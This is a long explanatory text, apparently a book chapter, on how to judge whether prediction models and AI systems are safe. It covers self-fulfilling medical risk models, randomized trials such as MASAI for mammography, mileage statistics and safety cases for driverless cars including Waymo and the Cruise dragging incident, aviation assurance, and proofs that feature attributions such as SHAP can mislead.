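For the fast-growing tumours this is (0 − 1) × (40% − 20%), a loss of 20 percentage points. The product is zero only if the group gets the same treatment as before or the treatment makes no difference to its survival.

The abstract concludes that models which stay calibrated are useless for decision-making. The published version's highlights soften this to "may be useless", and the radiotherapy example supports the weaker claim. If the centre had instead withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60%, since the treatment has no effect on it, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. A hundred patients would have avoided the side effects, as the centre intended. The theorem does not account for this benefit because it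 covers only the outcome that the model predicts.

It also relies on every patient with the same score belonging to the same group. Real models give the same score to many kinds of patient, and an average can conceal opposite errors. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) illustrates this with 50 men and 50 women:

| Predicted risk | Men | Their actual risk | Women | Their actual risk |
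|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 40 | 90% |
| 20% | 40 | 10% | 10 | 60% |

For men and women combined, the predictions are calibrated, because 40 of the 50 people with a score of 80% have the condition, as do 10 of the 50 with a score of 20%. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, they treat ten men whose actual risk is below 50% and leave out ten women whose actual risk is above it. At this threshold, net benefit is the number of needed treatments minus the number of needless ones. Using the model gives a net benefit of 30 for the whole group, compared with zero for treating everyone or no one. For the men it gives −2, so they would be better off if doctors treated none of them. For the women it gives 32, but treating all of them would give 34.

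Nobody knows how many models in use are harmful in the same way as the radiotherapy model, but some of the conditions that lead to this harm are common. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) states that most prediction models are built from records that include patients who had already received the treatment in question. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that doctors already use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating people with a poor outlook. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that researchers have observed self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions, with a direct effect on survival.

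However, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* that Britain's National Health Service did not use outcome-prediction models very widely. He thought the problem was less serious for diagnostic tools, since doctors would probably make their usual decisions after a diagnosis.

### The case for readable models

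The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should not use black-box models for high-stakes decisions when a readable model would do as well. She does not think adding an explanation to a black box is enough. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, quotes her view that such explanations "must be wrong", whereas a readable model needs none.

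Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate and would therefore lead to more deaths in medicine. Rudin argues that there is rarely a single best model. For many problems, a large number of quite different models predict about equally well, because the data do not determine which of them is right. The larger that set, the more likely it is to include a simple model, and developers who choose a black box have often just not looked for one. On this view, developers should have to show that no readable model comes close in accuracy.

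The pneumonia study supports her argument. On the second dataset, the AUCs of the five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared differed by less than 0.015, and the most readable of the newer methods had the highest. In a second test, which predicted which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days, their readable model had an AUC of 0.783 and boosted trees 0.784. The 1990s network's lead of 0.09 on the first dataset is weak evidence against her, because it was a lead over logistic regression, which cannot fit curves unless someone first divides the inputs into ranges. Her argument is strongest when the inputs are named quantities such as age or blood pressure. It is harder to apply to images, because a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a doctor.

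Larger models are also harder to read. The hospital-return model has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. In the paper, Caruana and colleagues presented only the six most important terms for each of three patients. A doctor can check a single prediction that way, but a dangerous term that affects only a few patients, as the asthma term did, might easily go unread.

A bigger difficulty is that reading a model reveals its rule but not what will happen when people act on it. The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted what the doctors knew. The radiotherapy model is about as readable as a model can be, with one input and two possible scores. Its rule that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner is true, and any cancer specialist would agree with it. The model is dangerous because radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and the model does not contain that fact.

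Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as cause and effect, since some would change if the developer added or removed other inputs. A readable model helps an expert ask whether a pattern would still hold if treatment changed, but the expert needs other evidence to answer that question.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend predicting how treatment affects survival instead of predicting survival itself. For the centre's patients, that would mean estimating survival with and without radiotherapy. The difference is 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones, so the centre would treat the patients who benefit. But the centre used to treat everyone, so its records contain no untreated patients for comparison. It would need evidence from elsewhere, preferably from a randomized trial.

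### The case for validation

Supporters of what Holm calls the Validation View, among whom he cites the philosopher Alex John London, think medicine already has a good answer to opaque tools. Doctors prescribe some drugs that scientists still cannot explain after decades of research, because randomized trials have shown that patients who take them do better than patients who don't. On this view, a doctor is justified in using a black-box model that has passed the same kind of test. Demanding an explanation as well would hold software to a higher standard than drugs and could deprive patients of a tool that works. An explanation that merely sounds right could also do harm by leading people to trust a bad model.

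In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose regulation based on this position. They would require validation before and after deployment, with independent bodies to test high-risk systems and liability rules to make developers pay for failures. They argue that validation is often more practical than explanation, which can be too expensive or technically impossible. But they say validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque where explaining them would cost little, and they call for more research on how far continually changing systems can be validated.

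"Validation" has two meanings here. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel mainly use it to mean checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. The radiotherapy model would pass such a check before deployment, and also afterwards if the check used the AUC. The comparison with drugs supports only the more demanding kind of validation, which measures what happens to patients. Researchers whom Holm cites on the same side do ask for evidence that health outcomes improve. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best design is a cluster-randomized trial, in which randomly chosen doctors can use the model and the others cannot. Such a trial at the centre would have found survival of about 40% with the model and 50% without it.

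### What a trial of 106,000 women measured

Few randomized trials of AI are as large as MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

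The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This was a good choice because the software's scores can be self-fulfilling. If a low score sends a mammogram to a single radiologist who misses a tumour, screening finds no cancer and the low score looks correct. The mistake is discovered only if someone follows the woman's health afterwards.

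There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% drop in interval cancers to an 18% increase. The cancer news site ecancer reported that AI-supported screening "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, which presents the middle of a wide range as an established effect.

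Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group had no more false alarms. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening* summarises earlier results, which showed 29% more cancers detected with AI and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is measured against the total of cancers found at screening and interval cancers, so it rises if screening finds more tumours, even if the number of interval cancers hardly changes. Based on the published percentages and the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. AI therefore found roughly 80 more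 cancers at screening but prevented at most about 11 interval cancers. Many of the remaining cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others may never have caused any trouble, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Longer follow-up, including deaths, would help show how many there were of each.

Even so, MASAI compared what happened to women under two ways of working, something no accuracy figure can measure. The comparison did not depend on whether anyone could explain the software's scores. For a Swedish clinic considering the same change, the trial is much better evidence than a high AUC on stored images.

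### What a trial leaves open

The result applies to women aged 40 to 74 in a national programme that normally uses two radiologists, and to the software and scoring rules of 2021 and 2022. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the comparison would be different. The results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, and developers can change their software many times in that period. A drug stays the same molecule, but an updated model may behave differently on cases that the old one handled safely. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) argues more generally that predictions act as interventions once people use them to make decisions, and that researchers have to measure their full effects in a specific context of use.

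Trials also report averages, which can hide harm to a small group. MASAI included more than 100,000 women but only about 175 interval cancers, too few to rule out harm to women with a rare type of tumour, for example. The calibrated model that served the men and the women worse than a simple rule would have looked good in a trial that reported only the overall result.

Holm raises a different objection, using an example from an article by Bjerring and Busch on AI and patient-centred decisions. An opaque system recommends removing both breasts of a woman with breast cancer. The doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but cannot explain why this operation is likely to work better than the alternatives. She may need to know that to weigh the loss against her own values. Holm accepts that validation alone can justify relying on AI in some cases, but not where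 doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. The argument is persuasive about what the patient deserves to know, but weaker as a defence of post-hoc explanations, because explaining how the system ranked the options does not show that the operation works. She would learn more from a trial comparing the operations.

A trial also detects harm only after patients have been harmed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in survival from 50% to 40%, the radiotherapy centre would need about 385 patients in each group, and more if it randomized doctors instead of patients. If the model caused that drop, by the end of the trial about 38 more patients would have died in the group with the model than under the old policy. The researchers could stop early if the difference became obvious, but some of those patients would already have died. This is the best argument for examining a model before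 a trial begins. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule by reading a simple model and asking doctors about it, before any patient with asthma had been sent home because of a score. At the radiotherapy centre, someone would have had to ask which tumours respond to radiotherapy as well as read the model.

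## Driverless cars and the testing of rare fatal failures

A trial at the radiotherapy centre could reveal the harm with a few hundred patients in each group because at least half of them died within six months. Deaths on the road are much rarer. In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes over the same distance. These figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND on whether companies could show that driverless cars are safe simply by driving them.

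Minor crashes are so much more common than deaths that they dominate any average. A driverless fleet could have half as many crashes per mile as human drivers but twice as many deaths. After 10 million miles, it would have had about 10 reported crashes, compared with 19 for human drivers. The chance that nobody had died would be 80%, compared with 90% for human drivers. The company would most likely be able to report truthfully that its fleet had half as many crashes as human drivers and no deaths.

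### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal failure in every mile. As in the example of the company's records, we multiply the chances of avoiding a failure each time, so the chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal failure is (1 − *F*) to the power *n*. For a very small *F*, this is almost exactly e to the power −*nF*.

After *n* miles without a failure, a tester can calculate how high the failure rate *F* could still be. The probability of a failure-free run of that length is e to the power −*nF*, which falls as *F* rises. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that makes this probability 0.05, or one in twenty. At that limit *nF* is 3.0, so *F* is about 3/*n*. The same rule applies to any system that either fails or doesn't on each trial. An AI system that has made 1,000 decisions without a fatal error may still make one in every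 333.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet must drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human drivers' rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Some carmakers accept 50% confidence for components. Applying that standard to the fleet would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time.

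The 275 million miles are a minimum because they allow for no deaths at all. By the same reasoning, one death on the way raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Showing that the fleet is better than human drivers can take far longer:

| What the tester wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
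| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance rises to 11 billion miles because the gap between the two rates is small. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better fleet about 99. Chance alone moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, so the gap of 25 is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. If the fleet were only 5% better, the required distance would be 215 billion miles.

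All these figures rest on assumptions that real fleets break. One is that every mile is equally dangerous, although a wet street late at night is riskier than an empty avenue at noon. Another is that the car stays the same. When a company changes the software, the old miles count as evidence about the new version only if engineers have some other reason to think the change did no harm. The roads have to stay the same too, since a record from city streets is weak evidence of safety on motorways. The human benchmark has also changed, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

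The calculation also assumes that the tester knows nothing about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that nobody would put a car on the road without earlier precautions that justify some confidence. He and his colleagues therefore asked how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. If engineers initially put the chance that it is bad at 10%, 50 million miles without a death reduce that to about 1%. If they start at 50%, the same miles reduce it to 8%. Kalra and Paddock's formula would treat both cases alike. But strong claims remain hard to prove with either method, and the researchers' result depends on how well justified the engineers' initial confidence was.

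### What the largest fleet's record supports

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the largest driverless fleet with a published record. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages:

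| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts every crash in which another road user hits its car, whoever was at fault, which is a demanding standard because other people cause many of these crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. Raw totals are misleading because they don't account for the number of cars on the road. The Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in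 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company was also putting many more cars on the road.

The company made this comparison itself, so an outside check is especially useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published one in July 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers started with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, and 64 of them involved Waymo cars without a driver. Over about 50 million miles up to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

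The injury result is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, although IIHS used a different method. Results varied by city, with 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven, which no national rule requires companies to publish. Other operators don't publish theirs, so nobody can say whether their cars are as safe.

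Another doubt is whether the average driver is the right comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk, asleep at the wheel or driving an old car. According to Waymo, nobody has the mileage figures needed for a fair comparison with sober drivers alone. But Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars of the model years 2018 to 2021, according to a comparison by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. There is good evidence so far that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

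The claim about serious injuries is also fairly strong. Three crashes is a small number, but even if that count was low by luck and the long-run average were nearly nine, the average would still be about 85% below the 58 expected. One weakness in the data is that Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it marks a case as unknown if it cannot get one in time.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, an empty Waymo was one of at least six vehicles in a collision that killed a person. In Arizona, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo. The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover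 and in a city they don't include.

If the other two were the only deaths in the 271.3 million miles, the rate was 0.74 per 100 million. With so few deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 2.3, or from an eighth of the national rate of 1.09 to twice it. The comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage. The national rate divides the deaths in a crash between two human drivers by the miles of both, while deaths in a crash with a Waymo are divided by Waymo's miles alone. A fairer benchmark would be higher than 1.09. But with any reasonable adjustment, two deaths are too few to establish whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate, or by how much.

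The 95% reduction cannot stand in for the missing figure either. If Waymo counted both deaths among its three serious crashes, most of those crashes were fatal, but the sample is too small to show whether that is chance. The mix of crashes has also changed. By Waymo's figures, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, examines this change against a human baseline. Some kinds of crash are more often fatal than others, so the average reduction in injuries does not show the reduction in deaths.

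The uncertainty will narrow as Waymo's cars drive more miles. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it would reach the 578 million miles needed with two deaths by early 2028, if there are no more deaths. Reaching the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% improvement would take more than fifty years.

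Meanwhile, both the cars and the roads they drive on are changing. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. This is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but it does not show whether the latest update introduced a new fault. Waymo's figures also leave out freeways. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a string of incidents, and that the company suspended freeway driving everywhere.

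### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why and published the firm's analysis in January 2024.

The woman was crossing the road when a human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The human driver fled. The Cruise car had detected her while she was crossing, but its tracking became unreliable just before the impact. It braked too late to avoid hitting her, then stopped.

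The car then dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, because its software had registered the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal collision but to pull over after a minor side impact, because a vehicle standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Engineers call the safer state that such a manoeuvre aims for a "minimal risk condition". A camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them as part of a person or keep tracking them. The car stopped after detecting a fault in its own motion, without having recognised that anyone was there. The woman survived with serious injuries.

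Pulling over would have been sensible after the collision that the software had inferred, but the rule was safe only if the space under the car was empty, and nothing in the car checked that separately. A human driver who had just run over someone would probably have known not to drive on, even without being able to see her. The failure is therefore hard to anticipate from human crash records, and it would be missing from the common type of simulation that reconstructs those crashes. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software would have avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence that the software can avoid human mistakes, but the method cannot cover mistakes that only a machine would make.

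When Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had by then driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of no such collision in 5 million miles is between 61% and 95%. Cruise could therefore have had an excellent record despite a dangerous rule, and more driving of the same kind would probably not have exposed the rule before it hurt someone.

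Exponent's explanation was useful in a way that many post-hoc explanations are not. It used the car's recorded data to trace a sequence of causes, and Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay put after such a collision. Cruise at first failed to tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended the company's permission to run driverless cars later that month. The statistics in the previous section depend on companies reporting what their cars do, so an omission of this kind makes them less reliable.

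### How aviation builds confidence before the first flight

Aircraft engineers met the same problem decades earlier, with a stricter target. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) cite a typical requirement that a critical system have a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying without a break.

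So engineers add evidence about how the system is built. In the process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, they begin with the system's surroundings, such as the weather, the rest of the aircraft and the ways its sensors fail. They write down what the system should do and look for circumstances in which doing it could cause harm, which is called hazard analysis. One hazard for an autopilot is pitching the nose down without a command. They derive safety requirements from the hazards, for instance that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and check whether meeting them would deal with every hazard they found. They decide how the system will work only after this check, then review, analyse and test the code to verify that the finished product does what they specified.

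The check has to be repeated whenever the design changes, because a remedy can create a new hazard. Engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay also have to consider what happens when that system fails. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was designed to avoid leaving a stationary car in traffic, but it was dangerous if someone lay under the car.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. They trace the failures to wrong or incomplete requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the engineers had not dealt with what would happen if it failed. Verification has a good record, but even a mature industry can overlook a hazard.

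Evidence about a system's design can be much stronger than a count of its successes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough suitable material. That argument holds however long the reactor runs, and it offers far more assurance than a count of years without an explosion.

Where engineers cannot understand a component well enough to argue in this way, they can surround it with simpler parts. A second system of a different design may catch the first one's errors, provided the two don't tend to fail together. If a camera and a laser sensor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, together they miss one in a million only if their errors are unrelated, and heavy rain could cause both to fail. Engineers can also add a guard, a simple and thoroughly tested device that monitors a few measurements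 and intervenes when they leave a safe range. A later section covers guards on AI systems that take actions.

A safety case brings all this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, so that a reviewer can see which conclusion depends on which test. A case for Cruise's cars might have included the claim that a car will not drag anyone after a collision. This would have required a smaller claim that the car never moves while a person is underneath it, which would have depended on the software locating every impact correctly.

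Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to challenge such a case while they build it by recording doubts, called defeaters, about any part of the argument. One defeater here would be "The software may mistake a frontal impact for a side impact." The developers would have to refute it with evidence, change the design or openly accept the remaining risk. They may still fail to think of a doubt, but writing doubts down gives an outside reviewer particular steps to question, which a mileage total does not.

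Waymo uses a safety case too. Before releasing a new version, it divides the possible hazards into categories, sets acceptance criteria for each and tests the version against them. It later checks this process against the crash record. This method handles software changes better than mileage alone, because it gives the company a reason to trust a new version before it has driven any miles. But it works only if the company has identified the right hazards and tested for them well enough, and a low injury rate is only indirect evidence of that.

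The people who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe, and Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. They also think the method is harder to apply to machine learning, because engineers cannot say in detail how a learned system will behave in every circumstance. Developers then fall back on testing the system from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby think gives very low confidence. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to justify their systems with safety cases. The 2026 study *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examines these arguments.

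## Feature attributions: what they can be proved to reveal

When engineers cannot predict how a learned system will behave, they often try to work out afterwards how it used its inputs. Many use feature attributions such as SHAP values. A developer might cite these values in a safety case to argue that a model for reading X-rays ignores hospital watermarks. Researchers have proved that such arguments often fail and have identified some conditions under which they hold.

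### One SHAP value for three models

Suppose a model has a single input, *x*. SHAP compares each case with a baseline, which here is a set of values spread evenly from −1 to 1. Because there is only one input, it gets the whole difference between the output for the case and the average output over the baseline. For the case *x* = 0, three very different models get the same value:

| Model | Output at *x* = 0 | Average output | SHAP value | Effect of raising *x* |
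|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(*x*) = *x* | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |
| f(*x*) = −*x* | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |
| f(*x*) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |

The attribution to *x* is 0 for all three models, but only the last one ignores *x*, so an engineer cannot infer from a 0 that a model ignores the feature.

A SHAP value other than 0 may not show whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's score. Suppose *x* is a patient's blood pressure, rescaled so that 0 is normal, and the model's risk score is the distance from normal. The average score over the baseline is 0.5. A patient with very low pressure, at −0.8, and a patient with very high pressure, at 0.8, both have a score of 0.8, so blood pressure gets a SHAP value of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 for each. Raising the pressure would lower the first patient's score and increase the second's. A doctor can guess this for blood pressure, but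 not for an input whose effect is unknown.

### Why guessing can do as well

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

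The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the case, and the baseline must include some values outside the range the question is about. If the baseline is the training data, one record with such a value is enough. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any specified way near the case and to follow a bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

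Under these assumptions, an attribution can take any value, however the model behaves near the case. For example, the earlier model f(*x*) = *x* can be left unchanged within 0.2 of the case *x* = 0 and lowered elsewhere until its average output is −0.3. The SHAP value is then 0 − (−0.3), or 0.3, although the model's behaviour near the case is the same. Lowering f(*x*) = −*x* in the same way also gives 0.3. The argument extends to models with many inputs because a model may depend on only one of them, and linearity then gives that input the value it would have in a one-input model.

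Bilodeau and colleagues define "no better than random guessing" through a test in which a person sees only the attribution and has to say whether raising the input raises or lowers the output. They score the person's rule by how often it is right when the output rises (specificity) and how often it is right when the output falls (sensitivity), in each case using the model on which the rule does worst. Always answering "rises" scores 100% and 0%, and tossing a coin scores 50% and 50%. The theorem shows that for any rule based on a complete and linear attribution, the two rates add up to at most 100%.

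The same limit applies to whether the output responds to an input at all, which is what the developer of the X-ray model wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues also discuss a cancer study that used SHAP to examine the rules on who may join clinical trials. The study concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the trials' survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that such a conclusion is more reliable than a guess. Their theorem only covers inputs that can take more than a few values, and a rule either applies or doesn't. But the effects of a rule can also cancel. If a rule improves the result by one point when it applies alone and worsens it by one point when it applies alongside another rule, its SHAP value is 0.

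The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that most attributions mislead. A developer could argue that training on real data never produces the awkward models in the proof, but attributions can also mislead for simple models. For curves of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, given a suitable baseline, the attribution at *x* = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens in models trained on real data.

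### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained the outputs for 20 test cases per dataset. Five datasets were tables covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three contained small images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects.

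To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each case, changed one input by up to 10% of its range, and ran the network on every copy. The results showed whether raising the input increased the output and whether the input mattered more than most others. They then checked how well each attribution method predicted these answers.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the case) are simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the case. They did much better on some of the tables but were often no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know in advance which method will work without strong extra knowledge about the data and the model.

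On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The image results are weaker evidence, because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate input, while a person looking at a highlighted image pays attention to whole regions. The networks used on the tables were also small, but small networks should be easier to explain than large ones, so the poor results for SHAP count against the developer's reply.

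### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues found the right answers in their experiment by changing the inputs and running the model again, and they recommend that people who have a specific question about a model do the same. To find out whether the X-ray model uses the watermark, an engineer can make random changes to the watermark's pixels and see whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount. A model that ignores the pixels always passes this test, while one that uses them may pass by luck, though this becomes less likely with every run.

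For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting a model whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, the test takes less than four minutes. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, so testing a single input takes only a few runs, but testing a large image would take far too many.

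The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Without one, the output could change sharply within a narrow range of values that the random changes missed. Assuming this limit does not help SHAP, because the theorem still holds for models that satisfy it.

A single gradient is enough to show reliably whether a tiny change in an input would change the output, since that is what it measures. The three models in the first table have gradients of 1, −1 and 0 at the case in question. For larger changes, a gradient can be just as misleading as a SHAP value.

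### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues look at a wider range of methods and ask what a person learns from an explanation. They start from the set of models the person considers possible. The model's output for a case rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. Suppose an auditor knows that a model is a straight line and that its output at *x* = 2 is 10. Infinitely many lines pass through that point. If the explanation shows that the slope is 3, only 3*x* + 4 is left.

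But an explanation that rules out only a few models may be useless. A decision tree divides cases into boxes and gives every case in a box the same output, so its gradient is zero unless the case lies exactly on a boundary. A gradient of zero therefore rules out only the trees with a boundary at that exact point, and the remaining trees can still give almost any outputs. For this reason, Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it makes the set of possible models less complex. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in the set can match random labels on a sample of cases.

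This requirement goes beyond faithfulness. An "explanation" that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, but it rules out nothing that the output did not already rule out.

Whether a method is informative depends on what the auditor already knows about the model:

| Explanation of one case | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the auditor also knows |
|---|---|---|
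| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the tree's depth, or that no closer case gets a different decision |

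An anchor is a rule that covers the case, such as "income above £40,000 and no missed payments", together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision. If that share is 100%, the anchor is informative for decision trees of any depth, because it describes the model's decisions across a whole region. A counterfactual can do this too. Suppose a bank refused a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with £45,000. If she knows nothing else about the model, it might also accept her at £31,000 or refuse her at £46,000. If the bank can guarantee that no smaller change would have altered the decision, she learns that the model would refuse her at every income in between. The programs that people use in practice search for a nearby case with a different decision, but do not guarantee that it is the nearest.

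Gradient explanations also become informative if the developer certifies that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the case. This holds for any differentiable model with a known limit on its slope.

Even an exact explanation can be uninformative. For a model like the readable pneumonia model, but without its terms for pairs of inputs, SHAP correctly gives the height of each input's graph at the patient's value, relative to the graph's average. For a 70-year-old, it gives the height of the age graph at 70, which reveals nothing about the height at 71 unless the reader knows that the graph cannot jump. A doctor who can see the whole graph can read the height at any age.

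Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods are hard to justify for audits, regulation or high-risk uses unless the developer supplies such facts. Their result classifies explanations as informative or not without measuring how much they reveal, so it does not show how shallow a tree or how gentle a slope would have to be in practice. The set of all differentiable functions also includes many that no developer would ever produce, and an auditor who knows how the model was trained can exclude some of them. The developer must then say what is known and show that it is true. This may be possible even for complex models, since researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly.

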